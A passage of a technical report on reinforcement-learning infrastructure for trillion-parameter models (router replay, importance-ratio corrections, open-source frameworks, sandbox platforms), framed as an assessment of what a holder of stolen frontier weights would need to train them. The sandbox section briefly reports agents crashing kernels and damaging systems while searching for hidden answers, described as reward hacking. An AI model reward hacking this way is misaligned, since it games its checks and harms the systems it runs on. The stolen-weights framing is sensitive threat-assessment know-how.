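Replay is also easy to get wrong. An early version in *LEGO-RL* was off by one position, so each token went through its neighbour's experts. The correlation between the two programs fell to 0.75, from 0.995 without replay, although the feature appeared to be working. A separate fault left the system with records for only 24% of tokens. Songlin Jiang describes two more bugs that sent tokens to completely wrong experts. In one, the engine and the trainer numbered the model's layers differently. In the other, the engine had made copies of busy experts and recorded a copy's number instead of the original's.

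Some researchers object to replay itself. *Router Drift Control* (2026) argues that replay biases the gradient, because the trainer computes an update for the experts used in the rollout even when the current router would choose others. *PR2* (2026) argues that replay may also withhold the training signal from experts that would become active after later updates. RadixArk offers replay in Miles but left it off in its main demonstration, an asynchronous run on GLM-5.2. *Miles v0.1* explains that replay may have little effect in asynchronous training, where mismatch has many other causes.

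### Reweighting or discarding tokens

Another approach leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it with the importance ratio, which here is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's under the same weights. In the example above, A would be weighted by 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and B by 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so the pushes would cancel again.

As with stale data, exact correction is unreliable when a few ratios are very large. Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction on a trained mixture-of-experts model raised the upper bound on the update's error more than twentyfold compared with no correction. Truncated importance sampling again caps the ratio, and the default cap in Miles is 2.

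IcePop discards outlying tokens instead. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) introduced it for Ring-1T, Inclusion AI's trillion-parameter model. If a token's ratio is between 0.5 and 5, the trainer uses the ratio as it is. Otherwise the token has no effect on the update. GLM-5's developers adopted the method with a narrower range of 0.5 to 2. The table shows how these rules treat four tokens.

| Engine's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Weight when truncated at 2 | IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | IcePop, 0.5 to 2 |
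|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules remove most or all of the influence of the second token, which resembles the ones that caused collapses in *LongCat-Next*. The rules differ in how they treat tokens to which the engine gave a low probability. *LongCat-Next* uses a rule based on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. Such a rule would probably keep the last two tokens, since their probabilities differ by only 0.02 and 0.009.

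These corrections add almost no computation. In a test with 16.8-billion-parameter models, the one trained with IcePop scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, on a mathematics exam than the one trained with truncated importance sampling. In Ring-1T's training, the mismatch and the size of the updates had been growing rapidly, and IcePop stabilized both. *Every Step Evolves* still lists the remaining numerical differences as a potential source of instability.

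Yu and colleagues argue that fixed limits mainly affect tokens the model is uncertain about, because the same disagreement between the programs changes a low probability by a larger factor. They propose a limit of 1 + λ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, the limit is 1.9 when *p* is 0.1 and 1.1 when *p* is 0.9. In their tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this limit gave the best average score of the methods compared.

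They also found that raising very small ratios reduced accuracy. But the chipmaker AMD did this when it trained a small open model, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). AMD kept ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, which would have raised the ratio of the second token in the table to 20 times its true value. It also used router replay, which should make such tokens rarer.

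### Matching the arithmetic

Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. Prime Intellect runs both the engine and the trainer in an 8-bit format. This hardly speeds up training, because converting the numbers takes time, but it greatly reduces the KL divergence.

Matching the formats in Miles requires applying the same rounding rules when the software converts the checkpoint, trains the model, generates rollouts and sends new weights to the engine. The hardware also limits the choice of format. The newer 8-bit format and the 4-bit format that Miles supports need NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The older A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so someone with stolen weights and only A100s would have to work in 16 bits.

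The strictest solution is to make the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical results. This requires kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts its throughput loss at about 61.5%. That loss has since shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that align pretraining, post-training and inference with minimal overhead, although DeepSeek had to replace NVIDIA's standard matrix library to get them. *Detent* (2026), from November, makes generation consistent across batch sizes at close to normal speed, and lists four projects that have made the trainer and the engine match exactly.

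GLM-5's developers needed exact repeatability only in the selections made by their attention component. They considered it impractical to replay those selections, which would have meant storing 2,048 numbers for every token. Instead, they switched to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same output for the same input, which solved the problem.

### Numerical error or a training problem

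Identical arithmetic can't fix the other source of mismatch, staleness, which occurs when the engine uses older weights than the trainer. Li and colleagues separated the two causes by also calculating the trainer's probabilities with the older weights. They then tested several corrections on a number puzzle, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One correction, score centering, subtracts the average push that causes drift. The model solved 8.2% of the puzzles before training and 46.5% after training without added mismatch.

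| Source of mismatch | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rounded to 8 bits | 26.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| Engine kept its initial weights | 0.2% | 20.9% | 12.2% | 32.0% |

Score centering worked best against rounding but did poorly against staleness. Li and colleagues explain that the rounding error stayed about the same size during training, while the error from staleness grew because each biased update moved the trainer further from the engine, which made the next update more biased.

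*Every Step Evolves* takes a different view of the numerical error. It includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, the gap between the programs grows by at least a fixed percentage at every step. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also treats mismatch as developing during training, and recommends lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. Each position may be right for different models. The tests by Li and colleagues lasted 40 steps and used small models without experts, so they are weak evidence about long runs in which changes of expert cause the largest errors. In the collapsed *LEGO-RL* run, responses shrank to a fifth of their original length, so a rule triggered by longer responses would probably have missed the collapse.

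### How engineers detect the fault

LMSYS published an unusually complete set of checks with its software for training Kimi K3.

| Check | What the software does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logged divergence | Compares the two programs' probabilities for the generated tokens at every step | Mismatch that grows during training |
| Fixed trajectory | Has the engine and the trainer score the same saved rollout at every step | New weights that reach the engine but don't affect its output |
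| Tensor comparison | Runs the same tokens through two versions of the software and compares intermediate results and gradients | Errors in how the trainer divides the model among GPUs |
| Weight-transfer checks | Compares checksums and confirms that each update changes something | Missing, damaged or unchanged weights |

The logged KL divergence never reaches zero, because the engine uses 4-bit weights and the trainer works in 16 bits. LMSYS treats steady growth above the floor of about 0.002 as the warning sign. In a 12-hour, 60-step LoRA run, the divergence stayed flat while the model improved, which suggests that a run can tolerate a small, stable mismatch for at least that long.

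A matching checksum shows that the new weights arrived, but the engine might still be generating with the old ones. If the engine's score for the fixed trajectory changes along with the trainer's, the engine is using the new weights.

Miles has another test for incomplete transfers. It fills the engine's memory with random numbers before sending the first set of weights, so anything the transfer misses remains obviously wrong. For router replay, *LEGO-RL* recommends comparing the recorded experts with those the trainer would have chosen on its own. The overlap was 99.6% when replay worked and 8.3% when it was off by one position.

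### What still depends on experience

Much of this was specialist knowledge in 2025, but the main remedies now come with open-source software. Liu and colleagues used Miles to combine router replay with truncated importance sampling, and needed only 24 GPUs for each run. Someone with stolen weights could do much the same if the software already supported the model's architecture.

Using the published methods in a new system still takes skilled work. *T1* (2026), which describes another agent-training system, notes that the basic code for router replay was available. The system's developers still had to write the software that captures the records, aligns them over many turns and handles missing ones. The bugs in *LEGO-RL* arose at this stage, and engineers could find them only because they knew what to compare.

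Agreement would be harder to achieve with an unfamiliar architecture. The selection component in GLM-5 created a mismatch that router replay couldn't practically fix, so its developers had to find another solution. A closed frontier model may contain similar components, along with fixes that exist only in its developer's training code. Stolen inference code would supply the engine, but the holder would have to write a trainer to match it. The published checks would show whether the two agreed, and the tensor comparison could help locate any mismatch, but the holder's engineers would still have to work out how to fix it.

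## Open-source frameworks at trillion-parameter scale

A holder of stolen weights who had to write a trainer to match a stolen inference engine could start from an open-source framework. By late 2026, several of these could run the whole reinforcement learning loop on models with roughly a trillion parameters. How much they would help depends on how closely the published runs resemble frontier training and how hard it is to add a model they don't already support.

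### Fitting the model and its rollouts into memory

The optimizer's records usually take up more memory than anything else in a large training run. *Miles v0.1* puts them at 12 bytes per weight for Adam, the most common optimizer, which keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages based on its past gradients. For GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that makes

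744 billion × 12 bytes ≈ 8.9 terabytes

RadixArk trained this model on 32 GPUs, so each GPU's share of the records was 279 gigabytes. That left too little room for the weights, so the software kept the records on disk and loaded them a piece at a time.

Frameworks combine several ways of dividing a model across GPUs. With sharding, each GPU stores a slice of every layer, and the GPUs assemble each complete layer just before they need it. Prime Intellect calculates that one layer of GLM-5 takes about 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The software fetches the next layer while the current one is running, so each GPU needs about 80 gigabytes for the two layers alone, which is all the memory an H100 has.

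Expert parallelism avoids most of this in mixture-of-experts models. Each expert stays on particular GPUs, and the software sends tokens to the experts instead of copying the experts to every GPU. Hugging Face explains that without it, the GPUs have to assemble every expert for every batch, so the model loses the benefit of using only a few experts per token.

The intermediate results of a 131,000-token rollout take up more memory than the model's weights. Context parallelism splits the rollout across GPUs, but the model's attention has to compare tokens across the whole text, so the GPUs must exchange data. The two standard methods of exchange didn't suit GLM-5's attention, so Prime Intellect wrote its own.

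Inefficient code can also use up the memory. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the training company Applied Compute adapted its software to K3. A straightforward implementation of K3's activation function, a formula that the experts apply to each value, stored more than 100 gigabytes of intermediate results per GPU at about 100,000 tokens. The company's version stores only the input and recalculates the rest, which saved about 90 gigabytes, a third of a B300's memory.

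After each update, the trainer has to collect experts from many GPUs, convert them to the engine's format and send them to the engine. Miles's standard method took 58 seconds for GLM-5, with 16 machines each for the trainer and the engine, and 53 seconds for Kimi K2, with 32 each. A newer method, in which the training GPUs write each piece directly into the memory of the GPUs that need it, took 8.5 seconds for GLM-5 and 7.2 seconds for Kimi K2. This method works only for model families whose weight names RadixArk has already matched between the trainer and the engine.

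### Which libraries could do this

In its March 2026 survey of 16 libraries, Hugging Face names six that handled expert parallelism correctly. Its comparison table also lists expert parallelism for AReaL, ART and SkyRL, but Hugging Face doesn't explain why these three are not among the six. The other seven libraries lacked expert parallelism.

LoRA reduces training memory, but with a very large model it helps most when it runs on the same backend (the underlying training software) as expert parallelism. According to the survey, five of the nine libraries could combine the two.

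| Library | Developer | Expert parallelism in March 2026 | LoRA on the same backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Miles | RadixArk | Yes | Yes |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Yes | Yes |
| ROLL | Alibaba | Yes | Experimental |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | Yes | Not for reinforcement learning |
| slime | THUDM | Yes | No |
| ART | CoreWeave | In the table only | Yes |
| SkyRL | NovaSky-AI | In the table only | Yes |
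| AReaL | Ant Group | In the table only | No |

Hugging Face found no library with router replay, but several have since added it. Most libraries in the table get expert parallelism from Megatron, an NVIDIA training library that requires engineers to rebuild each model from Megatron's own components. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA framework that avoids this step by training models written in ordinary PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, Molt ran at 92% of slime's speed. Molt's reinforcement learning code is about 9,200 lines long, short enough for an AI coding agent to read all at once, compared with 25,000 lines for slime and 62,000 for verl.

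A library's list of supported models can be misleading. *Miles v0.1* explains that for some models, "supported" means that RadixArk has completed a full-scale run, while for others it means a test on a version with fewer layers, or only tests of individual pieces of code.

### Runs that trained all the weights

The published runs differ so much in scale that their parameter counts say little on their own.

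| Model and software | Weights trained | Accelerators | Token limit | Rollouts per step | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-1T, 1 trillion, ASystem | All | Thousands | 65,536 | 3,840 | — |
| GLM-5, about 800 billion, prime-rl 0.6.0 | All | 28 H200 machines | 131,000 | 256 | Steps under 5 minutes |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion, Miles | All | 64 GB300s | 65,536 | 64 | 100 steps |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, Applied Compute's software | All | — | — | — | 50 steps in under a day |
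| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion, verl | LoRA | 64 H800s | — | — | — |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, Miles | LoRA | 64 GB300s | 4,096 | 64 | 60 steps in 12 hours |

Ring-1T is the most convincing demonstration of scale. Each step of its reasoning stage used 480 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. The finished model scored 93.4% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam, although that score reflects supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. *Every Step Evolves* reports that training concentrated on reasoning and left tool use underdeveloped.

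Inclusion AI trained its own model and designed ASystem around it, which are advantages a thief would lack. *Every Step Evolves* describes only one component, AReaL, as open source. The paper also explains a method for sending new weights in under ten seconds, and a scheduler for partial rollouts that starts each update once enough tokens are ready. The scheduler made each training step about 1.5 times as fast. Another team would have to write its own versions from these descriptions or use the equivalents in other libraries.

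A run this large can go wrong even when the software works. *Ring-Zero* describes a trillion-parameter run that used no human-annotated data. Scaling up the usual method produced reasoning that was hard to read and used more tokens than necessary, so the developers had to change the training procedure.

The prime-rl run is mainly a test of speed. Prime Intellect calls it "1T scale", although it puts GLM-5 at about 800 billion parameters and RadixArk puts it at 744 billion. The difference hardly matters for the software, because the engineering problems are the same at either size. The run used 224 GPUs, assuming the usual eight per machine. Steps of under five minutes would allow at least 288 steps and about 74,000 rollouts a day. Hugging Face reports that MiniMax's system handles millions of samples a day, though a sample may be smaller than a complete rollout. The published results for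 prime-rl cover speed and numerical agreement, so they don't show how much GLM-5 learned.

RadixArk published a reward curve for GLM-5.2, which it trained on command-line tasks. The run used 64 GPUs, half for generating rollouts and half for training, and the median step took 263 seconds. The average reward rose from 0.438 to 0.556 over 100 steps, but RadixArk cautions that one run isn't enough to distinguish this rise from ordinary variation. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA used Molt for a GLM-5.2 run with 256 GPUs for training alone. The reward stayed at about 0.56, but the run had only 28 updates, too few to say much about learning.

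Applied Compute's run on K3 is closest to what a holder of stolen weights would attempt, because an outside company trained every weight of a very large model that someone else had built. Feng and Bertoncini report that on a coding task, K3 took 50 steps, completed within a day, to match what a model of around 300 billion parameters had reached over several days. Their report is good evidence that such training works, but they don't name the task or give a score or the number of GPUs, so it's unclear how much K3 improved or what hardware the run took.

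### What the LoRA runs show

Songlin Jiang, the verl maintainer, estimates that training all of Kimi K2's weights would take at least 288 A100s if everything stayed in GPU memory, even with a 4,096-token limit. Of these, 256 would be for training and 32 for generating rollouts. Jiang's company, Mind Lab, used LoRA instead. According to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, the company used 64 H800s and reportedly came close to the results of full training with about 10% of the resources. The 10% figure must use a different baseline from Jiang's estimate, since 64 is 22% of 288.

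With LoRA, the trainer can update the inference engine in two ways. It can merge the added weights into the original ones, which keeps generation fast but requires sending the whole model after every update. Or it can send only the added weights, which makes the transfer quick, but the engine must support them and may generate more slowly.

For Kimi K3, LMSYS sent only the added weights. The engine and the trainer took turns on the same 64 GPUs. Over 60 training steps on math problems, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 43.3% to 76.7% (from 13 to 23 of 30 problems).

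Some of that rise may come from K3 learning to write shorter answers. LMSYS limited answers to 4,096 tokens in both training and testing, and marked correct solutions wrong if they ran over. That is a tight limit for a reasoning model. In an experiment described in *Miles v0.1*, a much smaller model averaged 14,070 tokens on problems from DAPO, the collection LMSYS used to train K3. The smaller model then learned from a teacher model to shorten its answers by 56% in five steps, with no reliable change in accuracy. K3 could likewise have gained many points by finishing sooner on problems it could already solve. LMSYS published curves for reward, exam score and mismatch, but not for answer length, which would have helped to separate the effect of shorter answers from that of better problem-solving.

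The K3 run was also small. Its 60 steps of 64 rollouts total 3,840, the same number that Ring-1T's trainer used in a single step, and Ring-1T's rollouts could be 16 times as long. The run shows that open software can train LoRA weights for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but it didn't test long agentic rollouts, sandboxes or updates to all the weights, which account for most of the difficulty of frontier training.

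Some developers have further reduced the hardware needed. LMSYS (2026) describes generating rollouts with weights stored as 4-bit integers, a format that works on GPUs older than NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A trillion weights then take about 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (xyzlabs) reports SphereLab's claim that its open-source software can train trillion-parameter models on a single machine with eight B200s. But even if a model fits on one machine, eight GPUs would generate rollouts far too slowly for a run like Ring-1T's.

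### Hosted training services

Some companies run this infrastructure for their customers. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, lets a customer supply the data and the training algorithm while the company operates the GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker became generally available in December 2025 and that Kimi K2 was among the models it could train. Product Hunt's *Tinker* describes the service as LoRA training for open models.

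Thinking Machines has since added Inkling, its own open model with 975 billion parameters, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Mind Lab offers a similar LoRA service, which *MinT* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes as managed infrastructure for training and running many versions of a model. Applied Compute goes further, offering customers training that updates all of K3's weights.

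These services would be of limited use to a holder of stolen weights. Each provider trains models its software already supports, so the holder would have to hand over the weights and persuade the provider to add an unfamiliar model, which would risk exposing the theft. The holder could still use a hosted open model to test whether a set of tasks and scoring methods works, but would need private infrastructure to train the stolen model.

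### Porting a model without its documentation

The inference engine and the trainer must each reproduce the model's architecture exactly. Every run described above used either the developer's own model or an open one with published documentation.

With documentation, supporting a model can take little code. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that three families of mixture-of-experts models each took between 668 and 1,451 lines of ordinary PyTorch, plus a little over 100 to rearrange the experts. Kimi K2 took only 34 additional lines because it closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, which the software already supported. Unusual components take much more work. GLM-5's attention needed about 2,200 lines of custom code in slime.

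Kimi K3 was harder to support because most of its layers differed from those of earlier models. LMSYS lists a new form of attention in 69 of 93 layers, a mechanism that carries earlier attention results forward through the network, experts that work on compressed data, a new activation function, and a new component for images. None of the existing kernels for experts worked without changes. The trainer also needed its own versions of the new parts, including a way to pass the earlier attention results between groups of GPUs.

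LMSYS did this work with Moonshot and NVIDIA, and the software was ready on the day Moonshot released the weights. The collaboration suggests that the engineers could prepare for the new architecture in advance, although *Miles v0.1* calls release-day support the strictest test of a framework because nobody can prepare that way. Applied Compute announced its own full training of K3 about a month after the release, and thanked Moonshot for publishing the weights and a technical report.

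Even with those documents, Applied Compute's engineers ran into a silent error. To save time, the inference engine multiplies two sets of K3's weights together when it loads the model and stores the product. After the trainer sent new weights, the engine kept using the old product, which corrupted the rollouts. The engineers had to make the engine recalculate the product after every update.

Someone who has a closed model's weights might have no documentation. A checkpoint usually lists the name and dimensions of each block of weights, which reveal much about the number and size of the layers and experts but don't fully specify the calculations that connect the blocks. For example, K3's activation function uses two constants, 4 and 25, that are in the code but not in the weights. The tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens, is normally a separate file. The holder also needs the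 prompt format, the markers that separate instructions, user messages and tool results. With the wrong format, a model may write fluent text but use its tools badly.

People disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Those who think it is serious point out that a new architecture may contain many unknown choices, and a mistake in one can hide a mistake in another. A nearly correct reconstruction might also run well enough to seem finished, and the holder might then train it for weeks without realising it is weaker than the original.

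One reason to think it is manageable is that the holder can test each guess. A model with a serious error in its calculations predicts ordinary text much worse than the correct one, so the holder can measure progress. Closed models probably also share many components with published ones. None of the published runs started from weights alone, so it is uncertain how far this would get a team that did.

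A thief who reaches the weights may well also get the inference code, the tokenizer and the prompt format, which are likely to be stored nearby because the machines that serve customers need them. These would remove most of the guesswork, and the main remaining job would be building the trainer. The inference code only runs the model forwards, while the trainer must also compute gradients through every component and divide that work among GPUs. Applied Compute's month with K3 suggests that an experienced team with good documentation can do this quickly. A team working only from stolen inference code would probably need longer, although AI coding agents could help, including the stolen model itself once it was running.

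## Sandboxes that run the model's code

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the model's whole answer is text, needs only an inference engine and a trainer. Training a coding agent also requires sandboxes, and a large training job may need tens of thousands of them at once. The sandboxes run mostly on CPUs instead of GPUs.

### One task from start to finish

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox platform in unusual detail. DeepSeek has used DSec to train and test its models from V3.2 to V4.1. Suppose one of those models has to fix a bug in an open-source program.

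The training software first requests a sandbox from DSec. The request names an image, which is a packaged copy of the operating system, the program's source code and the other software it needs. The request also sets limits on processor cores, memory, running time and network access. An example in the paper specifies four cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, and allows downloads from the main site for Python packages but not from the one for JavaScript. DSec chooses a machine, makes the image's files available there and starts the sandbox.

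The agent can now read files, edit them and run the program. Its changes stay in place between commands, so a package it installs early is still there an hour later. After each command, the sandbox waits while the inference engine generates the next one. Half of DSec's container sandboxes last longer than 17.4 minutes, and at least 1% last more than three hours.

When the agent finishes, the verifier runs the project's tests. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon platform where the trainer first copies the agent's changes into a fresh sandbox with the same image, so leftover files and processes can't affect the result. The sandbox's settings can still affect it. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference fixes, and 15 got different results under different conditions. For 11 of those, the result changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

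Finally, the platform either destroys the sandbox or saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk and sometimes the memory, so that the sandbox can restart later. The platform also uses a time limit to remove any sandbox that the training software has abandoned.

### Function calls, containers and virtual machines

DSec offers four types of sandbox, which differ mainly in how much of the operating system they share. An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the hardware (unrelated to the GPU programs also called kernels). If a kernel crashes, everything running on it stops.

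| Type | Separation | Speed and overhead | DeepSeek's main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Weakest, since tasks take turns in existing containers | No start-up for each task, least overhead | Short programs, compiling, testing GPU code |
| Container | Own files and processes, shared kernel | Fast start, low overhead | Software engineering, general tool use |
| MicroVM, a minimal virtual machine | Own kernel | Slower start, more memory | Security tasks, computer use |
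| Full virtual machine | Own complete operating system | Highest overhead | Android, graphics, other full systems |

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine without trouble. This suggests that a microVM uses about four times as much of a machine's resources as a container, though the two do different work and neither number is a hard limit.

Agents can crash a kernel by accident. Huang and colleagues describe one that searched every file on the system for a piece of text. The search reached a special file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Another agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and DSec saved tens of gigabytes of its output. Other agents caused damage while looking for hidden answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

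DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a crash doesn't bring down the physical machine. Moonshot went further for Kimi K3 and put every sandbox in its own microVM because, according to codepointer, aggressive agents had caused crashes and deadlocks in container-based sandboxes. Amazon kept ordinary containers that share a kernel with other workloads, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that Sandman would stop a malicious neighbouring workload.

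A microVM can start faster than a container if the platform restores it from a snapshot, which skips booting the operating system. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the CubeSandbox platform restored a small microVM from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.18 seconds to create a somewhat larger container.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a lighter option for small teams, which separates tasks by directory instead of using containers. It typically needs about 100 megabytes of storage per environment, while the container images that Huang and colleagues sampled were 4 to 12 gigabytes. However, its tasks share even more of the machine than containers do.

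### How 380,000 sandboxes fit on 160 machines

One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. It creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has run about 380,000 at once. At that peak, the average sandbox's share of the hardware was

30,000 cores / 380,000 ≈ 0.08 cores

250 terabytes / 380,000 ≈ 0.66 gigabytes

That is about 13 sandboxes per core. If every sandbox had requested four cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, as in the paper's example, the requests would have totaled about 50 times the unit's cores and six times its memory.

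Sharing on this scale works because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. On average, about 90% of DSec's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. If 13 sandboxes each kept a core busy 5% of the time, together they would use 65% of it. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model in two sets of training runs. For K3, codepointer puts the share at about 98%.

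Some tasks slow down when many sandboxes need the processor at once. Huang and colleagues tested a chess program on machines where background work was using half the capacity, and each move took 45.2% longer than without that work. DSec now gives urgent tasks priority and keeps unrelated work off the same physical core, which reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

Amazon's Sandman usually reserves two virtual cores and 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox, rather than sharing machines this way. Yet sampled sandboxes used only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had requested. With the same reservations, DeepSeek's 380,000 sandboxes would need more than 3,000 terabytes of memory, at least 12 times what the unit has.

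DeepSeek runs several of these units. Serving the millions of simultaneous sandboxes it mentions in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* would take at least six at peak capacity.

### Bursts of new sandboxes

Three million sandboxes a day is an average of 35 per second, but DSec has to create more than 5,000 per second at its busiest because training jobs request sandboxes in batches. The largest jobs request up to 32,000 at once. A batch that size takes over six seconds to create, even at 5,000 per second.

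DSec picks a few suitable machines at random and uses the least busy of them, which avoids the bottleneck of searching the whole cluster for the best one. If the chosen machine is short of capacity, it rejects the request and DSec tries another. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one unit, 200 rented machines handle about 30% of the overflow at peak times.

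A burst of sandbox requests can fail even when plenty of machines are free. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues sent 10,000 requests at once to agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers on a cluster. With the default settings, only 1,124 sandboxes became usable, because the requests overloaded shared services. All 10,000 worked once the team slowed the requests down and retried the ones that failed.

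Sandman delivered all 10,000 sandboxes in 308 seconds, compared with 547 for the tuned agent-sandbox. The gap mostly disappeared in repeated tests without network protection, where Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds and agent-sandbox took 259 to 301. Yan and colleagues also spent more time tuning their own system. A newcomer could therefore probably get similar performance from existing software, as long as its engineers knew to limit the rate of requests.

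They would also have to spread the sandboxes out. In another test, Kubernetes' default scheduling put up to 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on one machine, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. None failed when Sandman put at most three on each machine.

### Loading images that are rarely reused

Downloading an image usually takes much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) reports a start-up time of 17.4 seconds when the image wasn't already on the machine, including 15 seconds to download and unpack it. In Amazon's tests, the median time was also 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image, compared with 4.1 seconds when it already had the image.

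Storing images on each machine works well for a small set of tasks. Each of Amazon's runs used between 24 and 88 images, and in one set of runs about 80% of requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous one. DeepSeek's tasks are far more varied. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, which hold the code and other files for particular tasks. Together with the microVM files, these took up more than 130 terabytes. Half of the container images in a typical task served three sandboxes or fewer, so the image for a new sandbox was seldom already on the machine that would run it.

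DSec instead keeps the images in shared storage and fetches only the parts that a sandbox reads. In samples from five programming languages, sandboxes read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the image. Huang and colleagues tested the method with 8,192 containers on ten machines. The tasks finished in about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already in place. Downloading whole images first took over an hour. Fetching on demand also reduced the data written to disk by 57%.

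DeepSeek also stores the operating system, the workspace and the agent's tools as separate layers, which DSec combines when it creates a sandbox. Engineers can then update a tool without rebuilding every image that includes it. In a separate test, using ready-made layers instead of unpacking compressed files in each sandbox cut the total time from 79 minutes to 45.

Yan and colleagues chose not to load images on demand because it would have required extra software on every machine. That was reasonable with fewer than 100 images per run, but a training run with 100,000 different environments would need something closer to DeepSeek's system.

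### Memory held by waiting agents

An idle sandbox uses almost no processor time, but its programs and files stay in memory. MicroVMs waste more memory because each may keep its own copy of a file the host machine has already loaded, and they tend not to release memory they have finished using.

Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce memory use. The first let microVMs share the host's copy of a file, which reduced peak memory use by 40.2% but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. The second found data that a microVM hadn't used recently and returned that memory to the host. This barely changed peak memory use but reduced total memory use over the run by 21.2%. DeepSeek uses both methods in production, for different disks.

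Moonshot's platform, AgentENV, can also pause a sandbox while its agent waits for the model. It saves the contents of memory and shuts down the microVM, so the sandbox uses no processor time or memory until the next command. Saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, according to codepointer's account of Moonshot's technical report. AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* gives the same figures. A model may take many seconds to produce its next command, so pausing can be worthwhile even during a single wait.

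kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the project's own description of its software, puts the memory that production sandboxes have requested at 9.6 times what the machines contain. Codepointer's figure from Moonshot's report is at most 6.5 times. The project's description may be more recent, but either ratio would make a large difference to the number of machines Moonshot needs.

### When a GPU job is interrupted

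DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. An agent may be an hour into a task when this happens. Resuming the rollout requires the state of both the sandbox and the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools.

In DeepSeek's earlier system, the agent loop ran on the same GPU machines as the training job. An interruption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox running. To recover, the software read through a log of the agent's commands and reused the recorded results. It couldn't rerun the commands because some have a different effect the second time, such as a command that adds a line to a file, which would add it twice.

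With V4.1, DeepSeek moved the agent loop to DSec, where it survives the interruption along with the sandbox. While the GPU job is down, the training software signals DSec to pause the job's sandboxes. DSec freezes containers and moves much of their memory to disk. It saves microVMs as snapshots and shuts them down. When the GPU job restarts, it reconnects and continues from the same point without using the log. A paused sandbox resumes automatically when it receives another command.

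Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much time or computation this saves. The saving must depend on how often DeepSeek interrupts its jobs and how long the rollouts are. Someone who trained on dedicated GPUs would need the system less, though hardware failures would still interrupt some rollouts.

A resumed job also needs a record of which tasks it has already used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that saves its position in the task data along with each model checkpoint. Without this record, the resumed job might repeat some tasks or skip others.

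Moonshot uses partial rollouts, deliberately pausing unfinished rollouts once a set fraction of a batch is done. Kimi lists the ability to preserve rollouts and sandboxes among the advances behind K3's training on tasks of up to a million tokens. AgentENV can also copy a running sandbox so that a verifier can examine the copy without disturbing the original.

A sandbox can also outlive its rollout. If the training software cancels a request too late, the platform may create the sandbox anyway, with nothing left to use or delete it. During one of Amazon's stress tests, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents. Sandman now tracks every request until it has handed over the sandbox or deleted it.

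### How the platforms compare

| Platform | Developer | Sandbox type | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSec | DeepSeek | Mostly containers and microVMs | About 380,000 at once and 3 million a day in one unit |
| AgentENV | Moonshot and kvcache-ai | MicroVMs | 51.2 million during K3's training and evaluation |
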